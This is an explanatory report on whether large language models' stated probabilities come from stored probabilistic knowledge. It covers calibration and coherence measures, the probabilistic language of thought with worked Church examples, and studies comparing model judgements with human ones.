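# Whether language models' stated probabilities reflect stored probabilistic concepts

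## What a stated probability is, and what it might report

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, then train it further to follow instructions. People ask these models how likely it is that a patient has kidney disease or that a stock will fall. A model asked for the chance of rain in Leeds on a given day in June might reply "40%".

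The 40% is a respectable estimate. The Met Office's *Birchencliffe (West Yorkshire) Location-specific long-term averages* gives, for a station in nearby Huddersfield, an average of 11.53 June days with at least a millimetre of rain between 1981 and 2010, or 38% of the month. The network might produce such an estimate in different ways. It might store the figure much as a table does, work it out from knowledge of northern English weather, or write "40%" because similar numbers tend to follow similar questions. The difference matters to anyone relying on the number, since the three methods should go wrong on different questions. It also bears on the probabilistic language of thought, a theory from cognitive science which holds that concepts such as *rain* encode probability distributions over states of the world. If a language model had concepts of that kind, it could draw its 40% from them.

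### Four candidates for the model's credence

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers dispute whether language models have credences, but researchers still attribute them to models. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) groups the usual techniques into three: asking the model how confident it is, sampling it repeatedly, and reading its output probabilities. A fourth technique, from decision theory, is to observe what the model will bet on.

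The 40% on the screen is the *verbalised credence*, a probability that the model writes out as text.

The *token probability* can be read directly from the network's output, without the model having to state it. Before each token, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a researcher can ask "Will it rain in Leeds on 14 June?" and read off the probability of "Yes". Some of the probability goes to "Probably" or to words that make no sense there, so a common correction is to divide P(Yes) by P(Yes) + P(No). If "Yes" has probability 0.32 and "No" has 0.48, the corrected probability of "Yes" is 0.40.

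Another method is to ask the question a hundred times and count the replies. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this method with ten samples per question. The count depends on a setting called *temperature* (T), which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.40 and no 0.60, it answers yes about 40 times in a hundred at T = 1, about 31 times at T = 0.5, and almost never when T is close to 0. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) caution in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the variation among samples comes from the random draw of tokens, and that it can be read as uncertainty about the world only under an explicit assumption, which they call sampling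 faithfulness.

Lastly, a stated probability might report the odds at which the model would act. If a bet gains *r* points when it rains and loses one point when it stays dry, someone whose credence in rain is *p* expects to gain *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). Someone with a credence of 40% would therefore refuse the bet at *r* = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but accept it at *r* = 2, where the threshold is 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder (2026) use this conversion in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, with *r* set to 2, 4, 9 and 19. It relies on the strong assumptions that the model wants points and is indifferent to risk.

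The four figures need not agree. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) states that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". Even one of the figures can take several values for the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five models and four sets of questions. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

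### Credence about the world and confidence in an answer

The Leeds question is about the weather, but experimenters typically ask a model a quiz question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer to a four-option question and has it pick one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines confidence as a model's estimate that its answer is correct. This report calls that estimate *answer confidence*.

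The probability of an event is different from a model's confidence in its answer. For a fair coin, a model should give heads a probability of 50%, with near-certainty that this answer is correct. The capital of Australia is a settled fact, so any uncertainty about it comes from limits in the model's knowledge.

Matta and colleagues relate credence and confidence formally. They represent credence as a probability measure over possible states of the world, and confidence in an answer as the largest probability that this measure gives to any candidate answer. If the credence in rain is 0.40, the best answer to "Will it rain?" is "no", with confidence 0.60. A coherent reasoner derives the confidence from the credence, but a network might report confidence without having any distribution over the things the question is about. For instance, it could learn that its answers are worse when the names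 in a question are rare, and report lower confidence on those questions.

An experiment on answer confidence can show that a network forms an internal estimate and reports it. But the theory of concepts is about credences about the world, and such an experiment cannot show that the concept of rain includes a probability distribution.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) argues that an ordinary benchmark with an answer key can't measure outcome uncertainty either, because its questions have settled answers. The study tested 17 models on tasks built from US Census data, where two people with the same recorded traits can have different outcomes. Token-based scores were strongly predictive but widely miscalibrated. Models without instruction training overstated the uncertainty, while instruction-tuned models understated it. Calibration improved substantially when the researchers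 asked the instruction-tuned models to state a risk in words. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko and Okanović (2025) similarly distinguish factual knowledge (the capital of England) from probabilistic knowledge (the sex of a computer science graduate in the US), and they found that the models they tested did poorly on probabilistic knowledge.

### Measuring a set of forecasts

Suppose a model gives a chance of rain for each of ten June days, and it rains on four of them. The table lists the days from the lowest forecast to the highest.

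| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome (1 = rain) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| G | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| H | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| I | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| J | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which groups forecasts into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, weighting each gap by the bin's share of the forecasts. Here it rained on a quarter of the 0.2 days (gap 0.05), a quarter of the 0.4 days (gap 0.15), and all of the 0.9 days (gap 0.10), so ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 =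 0.10. Ten forecasts are far too few for this to mean much. With four days in a bin, the frequency can be 0 or 25% but never 20%, so even a perfect forecaster would show an error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that the choice of bins also affects the result.

The *Brier score* is the mean of the last column, 1.62 / 10 = 0.162, and lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. It rained on 40% of the ten days, so a forecaster who gave 0.4 every day would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.162 in the table.

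The lazy forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give wet days higher probabilities than dry ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains AUROC for answer confidence as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win. For weather, the draw is one wet day and one dry day. Four wet and six dry days make 24 pairs. Days I and J each beat all six dry days, which gives 12 wins. Day H beats three and ties with three, and a tie counts as half a win, so it adds 4.5. Day D ties with three and loses to three, so it adds 1.5. The total is 18 out of 24, or 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities,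 so if the model halved all its numbers, AUROC would stay at 0.75 while ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.19.

When researchers measure answer confidence they use the same formulas, with "was the answer right?" in place of "did it rain?".

*Coherence* is agreement of a set of stated probabilities with the rules of probability. Checking it requires answers to several related questions about the same day, which a table of single forecasts does not provide. Suppose a model gives rain a 40% chance and, asked separately, gives a dry day 70%. If these are treated as prices, the model would pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects £1.10, pays out £1, and makes 10p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a *Dutch book*. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which *Revealed Rationality*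 (2026) applies to language models, a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the largest guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. Their measure needs no outcomes, so it works on events that have not happened yet. It does not measure accuracy, since a forecast of 90% rain and 10% dry for the Sahara would be coherent but inaccurate.

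### Looking inside the network

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. For every token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer of the network reads and adds to. After the last layer, the list at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. If a probe succeeds, the information is there, though the network may not use it. *Steering* tests whether the network does use it. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream, such as one that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and checks whether the stated probability changes. The network computes the residual stream anew in every conversation. Only the *weights*, the network's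 fixed parameters, persist between conversations, so lasting knowledge about June in Yorkshire has to be in them.

### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is the *stored number*, in which the weights hold a probability for the proposition itself and the network retrieves it. Under the *stored generative model*, the weights hold knowledge of how states of the world arise (for weather, how fronts come in off the Atlantic and how June differs from January), and the network computes a probability from this knowledge when needed. Under *construction from context*, the network assembles the number from cues in the prompt and the text so far, without an underlying distribution. Presenting such a number as a report of an inner state is *confabulation*. Its opposite is a *readout*, a report that is caused by the internal state it describes and varies with that state.

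Good calibration alone does not distinguish between them. Keeling and Street report that some researchers who build these measures worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Four other kinds of test distinguish between them better. The outside reader in the last column is a person or a second model given the same text but no access to the first model's internals.

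| Hypothesis | Coherence | Rewording the question | Internal interventions | Against an outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | Nothing ties one entry to another, so rain and dry may sum to 1.1 | Same number, if the wording reaches the same entry | Editing an entry changes one number and leaves its neighbours alone | Model does better, since the number is not in the text |
| Stored generative model | Close to coherent, even for combinations nobody has written about | Same number, apart from noise; real evidence moves it | Changing a represented cause, such as the season, shifts all dependent numbers together | Model does better where its knowledge differs from the reader's |
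| Construction from context | Coherent only where the text makes the relation visible | Irrelevant wording moves the number | Changing the internal trace of a cue moves the number | Model does no better, since the reader has the same cues |

Each column is less decisive than it looks. A model may store coherent probabilities but report them badly, so incoherent answers don't prove that the stored probabilities are incoherent. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tests, where a violation shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, the measurement is unfaithful, or both. Coherent answers are also inconclusive, because a model that has just written 40% for rain can get 60% for dry by subtraction. Asking in separate conversations prevents this, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, take the same precaution when they compare a model's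 stated probability of a diagnosis with its decisions. If the model beats the outside reader, that is evidence against construction from context. A draw is weak evidence either way, because two models trained on much the same text may have stored much the same information.

In their intervention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues distinguish a confidence that the network computes only when asked from one that it "caches" and later retrieves. The network caches an estimate in the residual stream as it finishes an answer, then retrieves it some tokens later. This happens within one conversation and is different from storage in the weights. It leaves open whether the weights hold a probability, knowledge from which the network can work one out, or neither.

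A stored generative model produces a probability when asked, so the number is neither retrieved from storage nor made up. Similarly, someone asked for 17 × 24 usually calculates 408 rather than recalling or inventing it. A network that works out the chance of a wet June day in Leeds from "eleven or twelve wet days" and "thirty days in June" contains no 40% until the question arrives, but its answer still depends on stored information. Looking up numbers could not account for every probability a model can state, because one can ask about endlessly many propositions (rain on both Saturday and Sunday, rain before noon but not after) and a finite network cannot have an entry for each.

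If the prompt includes this morning's pressure readings, a network with a generative model of the weather will change its stated probability a lot, as a good forecaster would. A network that constructs its answer from context has no underlying representation of the weather for the cues to update, so an idle remark about somebody's umbrella can change the number as much as a falling barometer. One model may also produce its answers differently for different questions. It could repeat a memorized 50% for a coin toss and work out the chance of rain in Leeds, but base the chance that a named start-up fails within the year on the tone of the question.

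## Concepts as stochastic functions: the probabilistic language of thought

Cognitive scientists have worked out the stored generative model in more detail than the other two hypotheses, though as a theory of how people think. It grew out of the *language of thought*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975. Fodor argued that people think in an internal symbolic code whose parts recombine as words do, so anyone who can think that Ann is stronger than Bob can also think that Bob is stronger than Ann. This would explain how a finite mind can form an unlimited number of thoughts. But computer models in the symbolic tradition mostly represented beliefs as certain. Probabilistic networks could represent degrees of belief, but only over a fixed list of variables, so a network built for a contest between four players could not include a fifth.

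In *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015) give an informal and a formal version of their hypothesis. The informal version is that concepts combine like the words of a language and "encode probabilistic knowledge", which lets people apply them to new situations and reason about those situations by the rules of probability. The formal version is that "concepts are stochastic functions." A stochastic function makes random choices as it turns an input into an output, so the same input can produce different outputs. The concept *rain* might be a procedure that takes a day and returns "wet" or "dry", returning "wet" more often in some conditions than in others.

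### The Church language

The functions are written in Church, a programming language that Goodman and others introduced in 2008 and named after the logician Alonzo Church. Its basic ingredient is `flip`, which acts as a biased coin, so `(flip 0.4)` returns true 40% of the time and false otherwise. Operators come first inside the brackets, so `(and (flip 0.4) (flip 0.4))` flips two coins and returns true if both come up true, which happens 16% of the time. That probability follows from running the two flips, so nobody has to multiply 0.4 by 0.4.

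`lambda` makes a function, and `define` gives it a name. Here is a very crude theory of June weather in Leeds, with invented numbers:

```
(define front (mem (lambda (day) (flip 0.25))))
(define wet   (mem (lambda (day)
                (if (front day) (flip 0.85) (flip 0.25)))))
```

A weather front crosses the city on a quarter of days. The chance of rain is 85% with a front and 25% without one. The operator `mem` stores a function's result for each input, so 14 June stays either wet or dry throughout a simulation, and 15 June gets its own result. Without `mem`, each call would draw a new random sample, so a program that checked twice whether 14 June was wet could get "true" and then "false". The definitions don't list particular days, so they apply to any day mentioned in a question.

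`query` takes some definitions, an expression to evaluate, and a condition that must be true. The simplest way to run it is *rejection sampling*. The computer runs the definitions and checks the condition, discarding the run and starting again until the condition is true, and then keeps the value of the expression.

Suppose we want to know how likely it is that a front crossed on 14 June, given that the day was wet. In 1,000 runs, about 250 have a front, and about 212 of those are wet. About 188 more are wet without a front. The computer discards the 600 dry runs, and a front crossed in 212 of the remaining 400, so the answer is 53%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same result. The runs also give the overall chance of rain, 400 in 1,000 or 40%, which isn't written anywhere in the program.

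*Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* (Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum) states a theorem that the mathematical core of Church can express any probability distribution that a computer can compute. This is convenient for modelling, but it also means that the general hypothesis that concepts are stochastic functions rules out very little by itself, so an experiment can only test a particular program.

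### One query worked by hand

Goodman and colleagues introduce their theory with the game of tug-of-war. In a small version of the game, each player is equally likely to be strong, pulling with a force of 2, or weak, pulling with a force of 1. In any match, each player has a 10% chance of being lazy, which halves their pull. The side that pulls harder wins, and a coin flip decides ties.

If A beats B, how likely is it that A is strong? Before the match, each of the four combinations of A's and B's strength has a probability of 0.25. The table gives A's chance of winning in each one, first without any information about effort and then given that B was lazy.

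| A | B | Chance that A wins | Chance that A wins if B is lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| strong | weak | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| weak | strong | 0.045 | 0.450 |
| weak | weak | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| **Total** | | **2.000** | **3.350** |

When a strong A faces a weak B, A tries with probability 0.9, pulls 2 and wins. If A is lazy (0.1), A pulls 1, which ties with a B who is trying (0.9) and beats a lazy one (0.1). The chance that A wins is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.955.

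The four combinations started out equally likely, so after A wins, the probability of each is proportional to its entry in the third column. The entries in the two rows with a strong A add up to 1.455 out of 2.000, so the probability that A is strong is 0.7275.

Then somebody mentions that B was lazy. The last column now applies, and the probability that A is strong falls to 1.950 / 3.350, or about 0.58, because beating a lazy opponent is weaker evidence of strength. The probability that B is strong rises from 0.27 to 0.42.

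The same few definitions also support inferences that nobody planned for. With no information about B's effort, A's win raises the probability that B was lazy from 10% to about 17%. Although A does not play in the second match, its result changes the probability that A is strong, which rises from 0.73 to 0.79 if B beats a third player, C, and falls to 0.69 if B loses.

The program stored neither 0.7275 nor 0.58. The numbers it does contain, such as the 10% chance of laziness, describe how players and matches are generated. On this theory, a mind stores a generator, and every credence is the result of a query. Changing the 10% to 30% would shift all the answers at once, and they would still be consistent with each other.

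This also addresses an old objection to probabilities in the head. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that a mind that held explicit probabilities and could update them on any evidence would need a separate probability for every combination of propositions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, replies with the example of a room that may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities to ask about, such as the chance of a chair given a window. With 40 possible features, there would be over a trillion rooms.

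Icard models the small case with a *Boltzmann machine*, a simple neural network whose units switch on and off at random under the influence of the links between them. Its ten link strengths implicitly encode all 80 probabilities. To find the probability of a chair in a room with a window and a lamp, you hold those two units on and let the rest run. The chair unit comes on 81% of the time, compared with 24% when the stove and sink are held on instead. Icard proposes that a person's subjective probability for an event is roughly how often their internal model would generate it. The example also shows that a generator doesn't have to look like a computer program, which matters for any attempt to find one in a transformer.

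Icard does not think all credences work this way. Someone may be confident that P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different without being able to imagine more worlds where they differ than worlds where they are the same. The confidence comes from expert opinion and mathematical evidence. So even in people, some credences probably do not come from a generator of the event.

### The ping-pong experiments

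Goodman and colleagues test the theory on people with two experiments about ping-pong tournaments, a line of work that Gerstenberg and Goodman first published in 2012. Their Church program is a richer version of the one above. It draws each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. In any game, each player has a 10% chance of being lazy, which halves their strength. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

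In experiment 1, thirty people recruited online looked at twenty tournaments of three matches each, eight with single players and twelve with teams of two. After each tournament they rated player A on a slider from "very weak" to "very strong". The patterns of results varied how much the matches revealed about A:

- A beats B three times.
- A beats B, who then beats C and D.
- A beats B, who then loses to C and D.
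- A beats B, C and D.

The team tournaments had similar patterns. In one, A always had the same partner, so either of them could have been responsible for the wins. Every pattern also appeared in reverse, with A losing. The correlation between the program's predictions and the average ratings was r = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The median correlation with a single person's ratings was also high, at 0.92, which matters because averages can hide disagreement between individuals.

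Experiment 2 added the kind of evidence that brought A down to 0.58 in the hand-worked case. Twenty people rated A after seeing a single-player tournament, then rated A again after a commentator who always told the truth revealed that a certain player had been lazy in a certain game. The same definitions predicted the new ratings once the commentator's remark was added to the query's condition. The predictions correlated with the ratings at r = 0.97, with a median of 0.86 for individuals.

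These fits are very good, but participants in both experiments rated strength and never stated a probability. They also knew from the instructions that strength was fixed and that players had a 10% chance of underperforming, which are among the program's assumptions. Both the ratings and the predictions were standardised before they were compared, which removes differences in overall level and spread. The experiments therefore show that people's judgements move up and down with the evidence much as the program's do, but they don't test whether people would give well-calibrated probabilities.

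The same chapter reports a different kind of test, in which people watched billiard ball A hit ball B, which then went through a gate, and judged whether A had caused this. The chapter models the judgement with a program for noisy Newtonian physics. The program reconstructs what happened, removes the collision, and reruns everything after it. Two of the clips showed identical collisions, but in one of them a brick would have blocked B's path if A had not hit B. People gave A much more credit in that clip. Their judgements depended on an event that never occurred on the screen, which is hard to explain unless they had some model of how the balls would have moved.

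### What a good fit leaves open

Goodman and colleagues place their hypothesis above the level of psychological process. Church programs are meant to capture what people know and what follows from it. They leave open how the mind or the brain carries out the inference, so a person whose judgements match a query's results need not be running anything like rejection sampling.

People need not have a probability distribution in their heads either. The rule of thumb "count A's wins, and count a win for more if the loser wins elsewhere" would put some of the ping-pong tournaments in the same order as the Church program without using a distribution. But a simple rule needs an extra clause for each new kind of evidence, such as the commentator's remarks, and the program does not. That is a good reason to prefer the program as a description of what people know, but it is indirect evidence about what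 is in their heads. According to *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024), there is still no consensus on how neural activity represents uncertain beliefs.

Sanborn and Chater go further in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016). They argue that the brain draws samples from its model of the world and neither represents nor calculates probabilities. This would explain why models based on Bayes' rule describe human perception, language and causal learning well, yet people make elementary mistakes when asked about probabilities. For instance, people commit the *conjunction fallacy*, rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. On their account, the brain's judgements would obey the laws of probability if it drew infinitely many samples, but it makes these mistakes because it draws only a few.

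Suppose a person's internal weather model makes rain 40% likely and rain with strong wind 35% likely. They answer each question by imagining a separate set of ten days and counting the days that match. About a third of the time, rain with wind comes up more often than rain, and the person commits the conjunction fallacy even though their model is coherent. The mind may also adjust a count before reporting it, which changes the pattern of errors.

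This weakens the prediction that a language model with a stored generative model will give coherent answers. It should do so if it computes with the generative model exactly, but if it does something like drawing a handful of samples, it could contradict itself despite having one. Icard largely agrees with Sanborn and Chater about the process but differs over what to call it. Suppose a mind can generate wet days 40% of the time, but nothing in it stands for 40%. Icard would say that it represents the probability implicitly, whereas Sanborn and Chater would say that it doesn't need to represent the probability at all.

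### Language models as authors of the program

The ping-pong participants read about matches in English and answered questions, while the program got its evidence in Church code that the researchers had written. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) automated this translation with Codex, an OpenAI language model with extra training on source code. They showed Codex a Church program for tug-of-war and a few sample translations. Codex then turned each statement in a conversation into a condition and each question into a query, and Church did the inference.

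In their example, a friend reports that Josh beat Lio, then Alex, and then both of them together. To predict a match between Josh and a newcomer called Gabe, Church simulated 1,000 tournaments consistent with the story and gave Gabe a 23.90% chance of winning, which corresponds to 239 wins. The story then continues with Gabe beating Josh. The system's estimate of Gabe's strength was lower if the story also described Josh as tending to slack off than if it described him as rarely lazy.

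The 23.90% comes from a query, so we can't infer from it what Codex would have said if asked directly. But Codex did supply some numbers, translating "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, on a scale where the average is 50, and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues call the choice of such a threshold arbitrary, though they found that Codex generally picked reasonable values. They offer these conversations as illustrations and do not measure how often the translations succeed.

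In those conversations, the researchers had written the theory of tug-of-war themselves. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had a language model write the theory too. They argue that nobody could reason with everything they know at once, since the computation would be far too large, and that people instead build a small model of the situation in front of them. Their system imitates this in four steps. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, carries out the first three, and a separate program does the inference:

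1. Llama translates the observations and questions into code, leaving terms such as "strength" undefined for the moment.
2. It describes in English what else might matter and how the factors depend on each other. It writes eight versions, scores them, and keeps the best.
3. It turns the description into a program in WebPPL, a relative of Church.
4. WebPPL runs the program and answers the questions by rejection sampling.

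The researchers compared the system with people on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight related questions, and people gave five answers to each to show how unsure they were. In the first experiment (78 people), the stories explained how the sport worked. In the second (80 people), people had to fill in most of this themselves. The third (20 people) added remarks that other participants had made up, such as that a player had just had an energy drink or had pulled a shoulder muscle, so no program written in advance could have had a variable for each one.

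Llama also answered the questions by itself, both directly and after writing out its reasoning. The programs generally matched people's judgements better, and their correlation with people was mostly within the range of correlations between one half of the participants and the other. The advantage was largest in the third experiment. In biathlon the two approaches did about equally well, possibly because the human participants didn't know the sport. The researchers looked through the cases where Llama alone differed most from people and noticed that it tended to give too much weight to surprising results. A single loss by a fast runner often reversed its judgement of who was faster, even when the other results supported its original judgement.

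Wong and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at recalling what is relevant to a situation than at combining it into a coherent judgement. If so, a model could store the parts of a generator in its weights and still give poor probabilities when asked for them directly. But the evidence is limited, because Llama-3.1-70B is far behind current models and the researchers did not test any models trained to reason at length, which they expected to do better. The comparison was also uneven, since the system's prompts contained worked examples with complete programs for other sports, whereas Llama on its own got only the instructions and stories that people saw. Finally, the study measured success by similarity to people's judgements, which can be wrong.

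In the third experiment, the system's programs often failed to represent that a shoulder injury affects later matches and not earlier ones, until the researchers gave the system ready-made functions for reasoning about time.

Llama also wrote the probabilities inside the programs. In one program, a player has a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match, and an injury cuts their pull to 70%. In another, an energy drink multiplies a player's pull by 1.3. WebPPL calculates the final answer correctly from these figures, but a language model produced the figures as text, just as it produces a verbalised credence. The 5% could rest on something Llama had learned about sports injuries, or it could just be the sort of number programmers write for rare events. A good fit to human judgements doesn't show which is true, especially as many different injury rates might fit about equally well.

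Building a model on demand also makes it harder to distinguish a stored generative model from construction from context. The knowledge that injuries weaken players comes from the weights, while the story and the wording of the questions influence which factors go into the program. Answers from one program agree with each other, but if someone asks two related questions in separate conversations, the system may write two different programs, and their answers might not agree.

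Something must still persist between one program and the next. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, when people reason about other minds, this is a small programming language. They represent it as memo, a language with built-in terms such as `knows`, `wants` and `chooses`, and thinking about a particular situation means writing a program in it. They argue that no model of one social situation captures a person's understanding of people in general, just as no single circuit diagram captures the theory of electromagnetism. Other subjects, such as the behaviour of physical objects, would have their own languages instead of sharing a general-purpose one like Church. A person who wonders how likely Alice is to think that Bob wants the last biscuit would store only the vocabulary and grammar for writing a model of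 Alice and Bob, not the model itself or the probability.

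## Whether the stated probabilities fit a single distribution

If a language model works out its probabilities from a single generator, its answers to related questions should fit together. One way to check is with a *probabilistic identity*, a sum of probabilities that has to come to zero. Suppose that out of 100 June days 40 are wet, 30 are windy and 15 are both. Adding the wet days to the windy days gives 70, but this counts the 15 twice, so only 55 days are wet or windy. Therefore

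P(wet) + P(windy) − P(wet and windy) − P(wet or windy) = 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.55 = 0,

and the sum would still be zero with any other counts. An experimenter asks for the four probabilities in separate conversations and then adds them up. If the result isn't zero, no single distribution fits all four answers.

A model that fails this test may still have a coherent distribution but report it inaccurately. Research on human judgement shows how that could happen.

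### The Bayesian Sampler

People fail the test in a regular way, which *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) summarises. When an identity adds as many terms as it subtracts, people's answers come to about zero on average. When it adds one more term than it subtracts, the average is above zero, and with two extra terms it is about twice as high.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain such errors with a mind whose underlying probabilities are perfectly coherent. Suppose a person's internal model generates wet days with probability θ. Asked for the chance of rain, the person imagines N days and counts the wet ones, x. The fraction x/N is a poor estimate when N is small, because someone who imagines two days and finds both wet should not conclude that rain is certain. So the person combines the count with a *prior*,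 a general expectation about what probabilities are like. The usual choice is a symmetric Beta(β, β) distribution, which has the same effect as adding β wet days and β dry days to the sample. The person's estimate is then (x + β)/(N + 2β). Over many repetitions x averages Nθ, so the mean report is

(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, the person reports a true probability of 0.90 as 10/12, or about 0.83, and a true probability of 0.10 as about 0.17. The prior makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average but less coherent.

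The mean report is the sum of θ × N/(N + 2β), which depends on the event, and β/(N + 2β), which doesn't. In an identity, the event-dependent parts cancel because the underlying probabilities are coherent. The constant parts cancel only if the identity adds as many terms as it subtracts. Otherwise, each surplus term leaves a remainder of β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12, or about 0.083, in this example.

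| Identity | Surplus terms | Mean value with N = 10, β = 1 | Value if every answer is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0.167 | 1 |

For an event and its opposite, by contrast, the Sampler predicts that the mean reports add up to exactly 1. For rain and a dry day, the sum is (N + 2β)/(N + 2β). Individual pairs of answers still deviate from 1, because the person imagines a fresh set of days for each question. For an event with a 50% chance and N = 10, the average deviation is about 0.15, and the sum is equally often above and below 1.

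The theory also explains the conjunction fallacy if people draw fewer samples for complicated events. Suppose a person imagines ten days to judge the probability of rain, which is 0.10, but only four to judge the probability of rain with hail, which is 0.08. The mean reports are 0.17 for rain and 0.22 for rain with hail, so on average the person rates the rarer event as more likely.

The main rival is the *probability theory plus noise* model, which Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014. In their model the person has no prior but misreads each imagined day with some probability *d*, taking a wet day for a dry one or the reverse. The mean report is (1 − 2*d*)θ + *d*. If *d* is 1/12, a true 0.90 again becomes 0.83, and every figure in the third column of the table stays the same. The models differ in how much the answers vary. Someone judging an impossible event reports 0.083 every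 time under the Sampler, because no imagined day contains the event, but gives varying answers under the noise model. The bias is also a sensible correction under the Sampler but a fault under the noise model.

Both models assume that a coherent set of probabilities underlies incoherent answers. But a language model without such probabilities can show the same pattern. Someone who answers 0.2 to every question will score 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on the three identities, which matches the human pattern of no deviation, some deviation, and twice as much. Zhu and Griffiths note this for a fixed answer of 0.5, and add that people's answers do vary with the question.

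### Human-like errors in earlier models

Zhu and Griffiths gave the test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and twelve were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The models gave probabilities for each event alone and for combinations using "and", "or" and "not". The researchers told them to answer with only a number.

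In all four models, as in humans, the balanced identities came out near zero and the others deviated in proportion to their surplus terms. The larger model in each family deviated less, but no model was fully coherent.

The researchers also asked the models each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against mean looks like an upside-down U. People's answers show the same pattern, and the Sampler predicts it because the variance of its reports is proportional to θ(1 − θ). But a similar shape is hard to avoid on any bounded scale. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean *m* can't have a variance above *m*(1 − *m*), so they can vary only a little when their mean is close to 0 or 1, however they were produced.

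Zhu and Griffiths suggest why a network trained to predict text might resemble the Sampler. Under certain conditions, another theorem of de Finetti's lets one write the prediction of the next token as

p(next token | text) = ∫ p(next token | θ) p(θ | text) dθ.

Here θ is the hidden process that generates the text. The formula averages the predictions of every possible process, weighting each by its probability given the text so far. A network that predicts well therefore behaves as if it were doing Bayesian inference about θ. If θ is the probability of the event in the question, the number the network writes is an estimate of that probability, as in the Sampler.

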